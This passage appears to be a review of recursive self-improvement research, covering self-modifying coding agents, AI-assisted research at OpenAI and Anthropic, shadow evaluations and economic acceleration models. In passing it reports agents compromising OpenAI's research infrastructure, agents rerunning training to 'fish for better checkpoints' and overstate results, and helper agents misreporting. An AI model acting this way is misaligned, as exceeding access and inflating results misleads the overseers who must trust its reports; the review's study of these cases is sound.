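4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent.

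The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10*a*)) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. Any agent without a perfect score can still become a parent.

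The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, about the same as the best human-designed open-source agent. The successful changes included letting the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage, and attempt a task several times, with a model choosing between the attempts. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. When Claude models replaced o3-mini, the improved scaffold added only about one point. Some scaffold improvements evidently compensate for one model's weaknesses and do little for other models.

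### Removing the archive and removing self-modification

Zhang and colleagues then ran the loop with parts missing.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

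Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the improvement, but it also removed the system's ability to reject bad edits. The system kept the latest agent whatever its score, as long as the agent could still edit code. Hardly anyone expects self-improvement to work under that rule, so its failure isn't strong evidence that self-improvement needs a population. Suppose half of all edits add two points to an agent's score and the other half subtract two. A system that keeps every edit makes no progress on average, while one that undoes the bad edits gains an average of one point per edit, even with only one line of agents.

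The run that always edited the best agent so far is a fairer test of a single line of agents. Zhang and colleagues describe it as equivalent to SICA's method. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's improvement on both benchmarks, which suggests that rejecting bad edits accounts for most of the benefit and returning to weaker agents accounts for the rest.

Even that third is uncertain, because the SWE-bench scores appear to come from one run of each version. A run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gap of ten points is probably real but could be much smaller. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes the gap there less likely to be due to chance.

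One version of the system tests for recursive gain by having the original agent make every edit. It still keeps an archive and produces agents that program better, but those agents never do the editing. It finished 11 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 10 points below it on Polyglot. In this version, 32.5% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Improved agents were therefore better than the original at improving agents, given the same number of attempts.

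But the full run cost $22,000 and the restricted one $10,000. That works out at about $540 for each of the full run's 41 working agents and $385 for each of the restricted run's 26. Some of the extra money probably went on testing promising agents on more tasks, and better agents also cost more to run. With another $12,000, the restricted version might still have caught up. Its gains had tapered off by the end, which suggests it wouldn't have, but nobody ran it for longer. The experiment found that recursion helped for a given number of attempts, but didn't establish whether it helped for a given budget.

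### Good scores and good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at modifying itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing agents' scores with how well their descendants performed. The scores that earlier systems used to choose parents had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.44 with an agent's long-term potential for self-improvement, which means they accounted for about 7% to 19% of the variation in it.

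They replaced the agent's own score with the record of its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is

tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose two agents and their children each take ten tests. The first agent passes six, and its two children pass three each. The second passes four, and its two children pass six and seven. The first agent scores higher, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) has passed 12 of 30 tests and the second's has passed 17, so the second is usually the better parent. A clade's pass rate correlated with long-term potential at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. Part of its advantage over an agent's own score comes from using more test results.

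The resulting system outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and used less than half as much processor time. One of the agents it found matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related benchmark when both had access to similar models. These loops have therefore reached roughly human level at designing scaffolds for coding agents, although they started with a model that already knew how to program.

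The weak correlations make many claims of recursive self-improvement less convincing, because a rising score shows that agents are getting better at fixing bugs but is only weak evidence that they are getting better at producing good successors. Wang and colleagues used their estimate to guide the search, but that doesn't show that later agents produced better successors than earlier ones did.

### Improving the improver

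In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what an agent should improve, and the agent can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step inside the agent. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that edits the program, including the editing part itself. Being able to change that step matters most outside programming, where being good at the task may not make an agent better at modifying itself.

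Hyperagents were tested on predicting which papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, with five runs of each version. Median accuracy on the conference papers rose from zero to 71%. The starting figure is misleading because the original agent answered in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have scored 50%. A reviewing agent designed by people scored 63%.

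When the original editing part made every change, the median accuracy stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero without the archive, although the 95% confidence interval reached 56%, so some runs evidently learned to answer. As in the earlier work, removing the archive meant each new agent automatically replaced the last one, so the comparison has the same flaw. This time, the study also lacked a version that always built on the best agent so far.

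The same researchers also made the most direct measurement of recursive gain in any of these systems. They took an editing part, froze it, and gave it 50 attempts to improve an agent at an unfamiliar task, grading answers to olympiad maths problems. The measure is how much the best resulting agent improves on the starting one:

| What came from earlier runs | Improvement after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
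| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that does tasks | 10 points |
| Only the part that edits | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The underlying model was frozen and the number of attempts was the same in each case, so the difference came almost entirely from the improved editing part. That part had developed a way to track which changes had worked and a memory for explanations and plans. In one note, it recorded that an earlier change had overcorrected and made the agent accept nearly every paper. This was a real recursive gain, because these tools helped with a task that the editing part had never seen.

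The improvement was probably a single large step, however. The maths-grading agent also started at zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an editor that knew to fix this would gain many points at once. When the full system ran for 200 rounds, agents that began with the improved editor reached 64% and agents that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The improved editor therefore gave agents a head start but didn't clearly raise their final score. A frozen editor had also reached 63% in 50 attempts, so the longer run with further self-modification added almost nothing.

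Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The model, the tasks, the tests and the main method of choosing parents stayed fixed. To test for acceleration, someone would have to measure several generations of editors in the same way and check whether each one improves on the last by as much as before.

### AlphaEvolve and the research loops of 2026

Agents can also improve the training of the model they run on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is an evolutionary search over a population of programs. Gemini models propose changes to the programs instead of making them at random, and the system scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its programs sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as an example of discovered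 algorithms feeding back into the infrastructure of AI development.

That is a feedback loop, since a system built on Gemini shortened Gemini's training. But the gain per round was small. If each generation shortened training by another 1%, halving the time would take 69 generations. DeepMind didn't show that the faster training made the next version of AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements, so the result doesn't measure recursive gain.

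Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called AutoResearch in March 2026. A coding agent changes the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. The loop keeps only one current version, so this is directed improvement with a test for rejecting failures. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Together, those changes cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

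AutoResearch shows that a single line of successive versions can make steady progress on real training code when a reliable score is available. Only about 3% of the agent's ideas worked, so its judgement was still poor. The process was not recursive, because the agent stayed the same and the small model it trained did none of the research.

Weco AI, which sells a research agent called AIDE, makes a stronger claim for its experimental system AIDE². Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes an outer loop that rewrites an inner research agent and selects the improvements. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days of this, the inner agent beat a version that human experts had tuned by hand for two years, and that Weco called the result the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. AI Agent Store (2026) described the claim as "Level-1" recursive self-improvement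 and noted in July that the code and the material needed to reproduce the result were still to come.

The comparison of eight days with two years is impressive, but it leaves out how much computation each side used, and the loop could build on an agent that people had already designed. It also compares research agents rather than improvers, so it doesn't measure recursive gain. The Hyperagents experiment came closer to measuring that gain four months earlier, though its headline result was smaller.

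### Whether selection is necessary

Jeff Clune, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman make the best-known case for selection. They study open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed goal, and argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal usually don't look like progress towards it. A system that keeps only what scores better will therefore reach a dead end, while one that keeps anything new and interesting may happen to collect the steps it needs.

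Lehman and Stanley demonstrated this with a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends came close to the exit. Only three of 40 runs solved the maze when they selected controllers for getting closer to the exit, compared with 39 of 40 when they ignored the exit and rewarded any behaviour they hadn't seen before. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a milder example. The line that led to its best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored worse than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, and a system that always built on its best agent would have abandoned both.

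Clune, who helped lead the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has argued since 2019 that algorithms that search for their own designs, learning rules and training problems may be the fastest route to general AI. In this view, nobody can predict which odd variant will matter, so better reasoning can't replace trying many different ones.

Alternatively, selection may make up for weak judgement. An agent that could predict which edits would help would not need to try several and discard most of them. Programmers often break a program on purpose while reorganising it, because they expect it to work better afterwards. They plan their way through the temporary drop in performance, without keeping a population of rival programs. Following its score was a bad strategy for the robot in the maze because the robot had no map and could not reason about walls.

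Several results fit this explanation better than a strict need for populations. A single lineage that could reject bad edits achieved two-thirds of the improvement. A better estimate of which agents were promising cut the computation needed for the search by more than half. According to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, the system needs so much computation because current models can't yet match the reasoning of skilled experts. Test noise is another reason to keep several agents. With 60 tasks, a score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the highest-scoring agent may only have been lucky.

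*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) provides similar evidence. Its agent writes itself new tools while working on each problem, with no population and no earlier rounds of self-improvement. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it solved five more (8.3 percentage points) than the best of three earlier self-improving agents, each of which had needed more than 500 hours of preparation. Some of that advantage may come from a better underlying model, but we would expect roughly that if selection had been compensating for weaker models.

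But better judgement may not entirely remove the need for variety. Wang and colleagues got their better estimates by comparing agents' descendants, which requires several lines of descent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* warns that a judge which favours familiar edits can eliminate the unusual branches that an archive is meant to protect. Human researchers, who have the best judgement available, still work in many competing groups.

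The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that an agent's improvement slows or stops once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, and describes a new method meant to overcome this limit. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that if an AI can't tell whether its own work is good, the loop may stop after the first round. An archive doesn't solve this problem, because choosing which agents get more descendants still relies on the same tests.

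Current agents need a way to reject bad edits, and a population seems to help them, but nobody has shown that a population is necessary. If it mainly compensates for models' weak judgement, its advantage should shrink as models improve. These experiments can't show whether it does. Zelikman and colleagues compared strong and weak models but always kept a single lineage. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents experiments compared agents with and without an archive, but did not repeat the comparison for weaker and stronger models.

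## AI systems working on their successors inside the labs

The agents that rewrote their own scaffolds ran on models that stayed the same. At AI companies, agents now help build the next model, so the model changes too. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI trained with substantial help from earlier models.

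This counts as directed improvement, since engineers and agents usually have a reason for each change and put the changes that work into a single next model. The process also starts near human level, because the agents could already program well when the labs began to rely on them. It therefore provides some evidence about whether improvement continues past human level, but almost none about whether a system that starts out weak can reach that level.

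People still provide much of what the loop needs. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). When they discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, they shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks. At Anthropic, engineers can give the company's model, Claude, a vague problem and let it find a method, but they still choose the goal. Both companies also pay for the computing power, which comes from outside the loop.

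### Code, experiments and hours

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. For example, if an agent writes 400 lines where a person would have written 100, measured output is four times as high even though the code does the same job.

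In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with working without AI. The median answer was four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

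Some of the most impressive examples are jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A company probably wouldn't have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

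OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. One person running four agents for a little over six hours each would reach that ratio. An agent's hours count the same whether it solves the problem or reaches a dead end. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

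OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents. A smaller sign of the agents' usefulness is that fewer people now come to the office hours that several teams set up for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them.

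On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set that target in October 2025, along with a target of a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The intern needs a good deal of supervision. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

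High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, which is weak evidence that people still make the decisions. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system, while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

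The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns that real training runs haven't become 52 times faster. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code. This comparison is probably the closest the labs' figures come to measuring how good successive models are at improving AI.

Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4 at making a small training program faster, but that improvement doesn't measure recursive gain. Anthropic's staff, chips and training data also changed in the eleven months between the two models, and nobody has worked out how much of the improvement came from Claude's own contributions. Speeding up a small training program is also a different skill from making a model more intelligent. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini had a similar limitation, because it made training cheaper but didn't show that AlphaEvolve's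 next search would go better.

OpenAI's "RSI Index" gives models a single score for debugging research systems, optimising the code that runs on chips, improving training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the score isn't a pass rate or a measure of how close a model is to recursive self-improvement.

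The individual tests are easier to interpret. For one, OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which would be 32 of the 41. This was below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip, but OpenAI says success on such a small task doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the frontier.

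Two months later, in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a "High" rating for self-improvement, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports. The rating concerns a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI. It is a category with a threshold that OpenAI chose, so it doesn't measure how much faster development has become or whether the speed-up is growing.

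Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes a newer benchmark, FrontierML, with 21 tasks based on real work at AI labs and universities. An agent gets twelve hours and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computation, and has to deliver a working model. Stronger agents reliably did better with more money. Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, presents this as AI spending money to improve itself. But the agent usually trains a different, smaller model for a particular job and is not changed itself. The benchmark mainly measures how well an agent can use outside resources, which is useful to a lab but provides little evidence about what would happen if those resources stopped growing.

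### An open problem with a score

Anthropic has also tested agents on a problem where the method was left open. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The measure is

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

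so if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working a 40-hour week have 80 hours between them, so the agents had about ten times as long. This makes the comparison a poor guide to who is the better researcher, though the extra time may not matter much to a company that can run agents in parallel at that price. Anthropic adds that the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

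Those scoring rules gave the agents a reliable way to tell whether an idea worked, so they could try one, check the score, and try another. A lot of AI research depends on decisions that have no such score, such as which topic to pick or whether six weeks of disappointing results mean the idea is wrong.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement using its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in an open-ended investigation, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos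 Preview won 64%.

The moments were ones where the person was known to have done badly, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose *q* is the share of all decisions at which a researcher takes a wrong turn. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would win

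0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of the time overall, which passes one half only if *q* is above 68%. Researchers at a leading lab presumably don't go wrong in two decisions out of three, so in ordinary use the person's choice would still usually be at least as good.

The increase from 51% to 64% is more interesting than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain. This conclusion also depends on a Claude model being a fair judge of other Claude models.

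### The shadow evaluations

The strongest evidence against the idea that agents can already do research alone comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Princeton and other institutions. The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked an author of the original paper to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't online yet, and the grader has spent months on the same problem.

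One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of credit for using the model. It also had computing power for experiments, full internet access, and several AI tools that could review its drafts.

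The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the writing was impenetrable and the conclusions didn't follow from the experiments. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "proof by example".

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. The chatbot agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

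The agents then failed to change their approach. One agent's reviewer repeatedly rejected its drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. A researcher might have started over, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but contained little of substance. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235, so each stopped with more than half its money left.

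The engineering went much better than people had expected. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to deal with a bug in the scaffold and a few other practical matters. The agents didn't fake results either. Helper agents misreported something five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

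Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, that the graders knew an AI had written them, and that the graders might have preferred their own approach. Some outside experts think a stricter scaffold would fix part of the problem, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. The team had partly checked this by repeating the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent found better data, but it also ran experiments too small to settle anything and made no new contribution. It had the opposite budget problem from the earlier agent, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

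Kapoor's team published in August 2026, before the stronger models GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. It had also left out Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of long professional tasks, but we can't infer from that score whether it would abandon a bad research idea in time. The two rejections reflect what models could do in mid-2026, and Kapoor's team is still running new tests.

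### Rediscovering a known improvement

A second experiment avoids the problem of human graders. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a new training technique and compared the gains with those from a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU hours.

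On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains. But its method made training much slower, and accounting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved none of the gains, though Anthropic's restrictions on it may be part of the reason.

Both agents claimed more than they had found. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Because training is noisy, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, with no improvement in the method. There was little cheating of this kind in the shadow evaluations, perhaps because the agents had no single score to push up. Because agents can overstate their results, someone at a lab has to check them, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

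Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training and remembered its details. Neither matched its results. Astra came closest with a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after some bad results. This complicates the conclusion that agents can do the engineering and lack only the ideas, because these models had the idea and still couldn't get its full benefit.

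### Whether judgement is the bottleneck

Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up, but doubts that this will delay progress for long. It argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. Even if agents never develop judgement, each researcher could direct far more work than before. Judgement may also be another skill that models lack for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes.

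Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than raising a well-defined score, and that faster progress may not require fully automating open-ended research. But they object to treating success at one kind of work as evidence about the other.

The two sides also mean different things by "open-ended". Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, with another Claude as the judge. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. The task was open-ended in that nobody had told Claude where to look, but anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. Success in the shadow evaluations is much harder to recognise,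 even for a person. So Claude could be excellent at the first kind of task and poor at the second.

A larger study reached a similar conclusion. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents that shared a server for their papers and reviewed each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

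If agents recognise bad research better than they avoid producing it, they have the kind of gap between generating and checking that Song and colleagues measured in language models. A lab could exploit this gap in training by rewarding a model for research that an AI reviewer rates highly. The shadow evaluations can't show whether this would work. The AI reviewers correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Someone would have to check that the AI reviewers also accept good papers.

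Present evidence suggests that weak judgement limits what the agents can do alone, though this limit is probably shrinking. It is harder to say how much it slows a lab down, because a few people can make the decisions while thousands of agents carry them out. The loop would then depend on human judgement, as it does now, and would go only as fast as those people could read the results. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

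### Speed and compounding

The laboratory figures are good evidence that AI speeds up many parts of AI research, but they can't show that the gains compound. Suppose a lab used to take twelve months to produce a new model, and agents cut this to six. If the agents' help stays at that level, each later model also takes six months, so the lab is twice as fast but isn't accelerating. For the gains to compound, each model would have to further shorten the time needed for an equally large improvement, with the same number of chips and people. No lab has held those constant, and labs have been buying chips as fast as they can.

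No lab has reported a case in which people were absent from the important decisions. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. That finding is limited to disclosed systems, and most of this work happens in private. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February that AI research would be automated almost entirely out of public view.

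Outsiders therefore depend on companies with a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models whose usefulness they are reporting, and both want to influence how governments regulate them. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal for the research intern, defined the term, took the measurements and graded the result. The companies do publish caveats that weaken their headline claims, including the 127 moments at which Claude usually lost to the researcher. Some of the critics who designed the shadow evaluations are also known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they say so in the paper. Outsiders can check only part of the team's interpretation, because the team has released the graders' reviews but detailed logs only for the chatbot question. The other original paper isn't public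 yet.

Three figures would be more useful than another count of lines of code: the share of the research process a lab has automated, the computing power it gives to AI-directed experiments, and the share of each new model's improvement that comes from an AI's ideas. Sarma and colleagues found that no frontier lab reports these figures systematically.

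## Economic models, bottlenecks and forecasts

Without those figures, economists have used public data to estimate whether AI progress could keep speeding up on its own. In their models, they hold the number of people and chips fixed, which no lab has done in practice, and calculate whether each improvement in AI would still make the next one come sooner.

### The acceleration condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with three quantities. Research effort (*R*), which combines people, AI agents and the chips they use for experiments, raises algorithmic efficiency (*A*). Higher efficiency raises AI ability (*C*) because the same training computation produces a better model. Better models then add to research effort.

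In the simplest version, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

*R*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

where *a* is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress and *b* is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If growth is steady, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast, which means that

*a*/*b* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*

This ratio is the return to research, *r*. It is useful because both growth rates are at least roughly measurable.

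Now suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency raises ability by *c*%, and a 1% rise in ability raises research effort by *e*%. (Economists call such percentages elasticities.) With people and chips fixed, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* to the power *aec* − *b*. It goes up as *A* goes up only if *aec* is greater than *b*, or

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Suppose *b* = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If the product is 0.5, the next three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months, so progress keeps slowing but never stops. If the product is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. If it is 1.5, the next three doublings take about 8, 6 and 4 months, and infinitely many would fit into three and a half years, so the product can't stay at 1.5 forever. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the assumption that the product is at least 1.

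### Putting numbers in

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have risen about threefold a year, and research staff and experimental chips to have grown at about the same rate, so *r* is 1. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling a model's training computation adds about seven points. They assume that a tripling of efficiency does the same, which makes *c* about 6.5 if *e* is the proportional rise in research effort per point. The condition becomes

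1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1

so *e* has to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Their best figure for *e* comes from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so productivity rose about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, so the loop would fade.

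The inputs are weak, starting with the survey. The staff were describing Mythos Preview, not the model at the end of the 16 points, and they probably overestimated their gains. Their answers also covered only the work that people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

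The return to research is just as uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the size of the models and on how much of the training process they cover. If the other inputs stay the same, the threshold moves a long way:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
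| 2.5-fold (largest models, pretraining only) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure used above) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (the whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% per point would already be enough.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. If the first eight points raised productivity 1.5-fold and the last eight accounted for the rest of the increase, the recent gain would be about 13% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect *e* to keep rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. This kind of loop couldn't start from a model as weak as GPT-1, for which *e* was close to zero. People first had to build a model good enough to help with research.

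Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been gaining points on the company's own version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain.

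A doubled pace doesn't mean that Anthropic has passed the threshold. Suppose staff and chips keep growing as before, and the product is 0.56. Every 1% they add to research effort leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

so algorithmic progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, and would then stay at that speed. METR's result therefore fits a loop well below the threshold about as well as one that has just crossed it. What would distinguish them is whether the pace keeps rising when the outside inputs stop growing.

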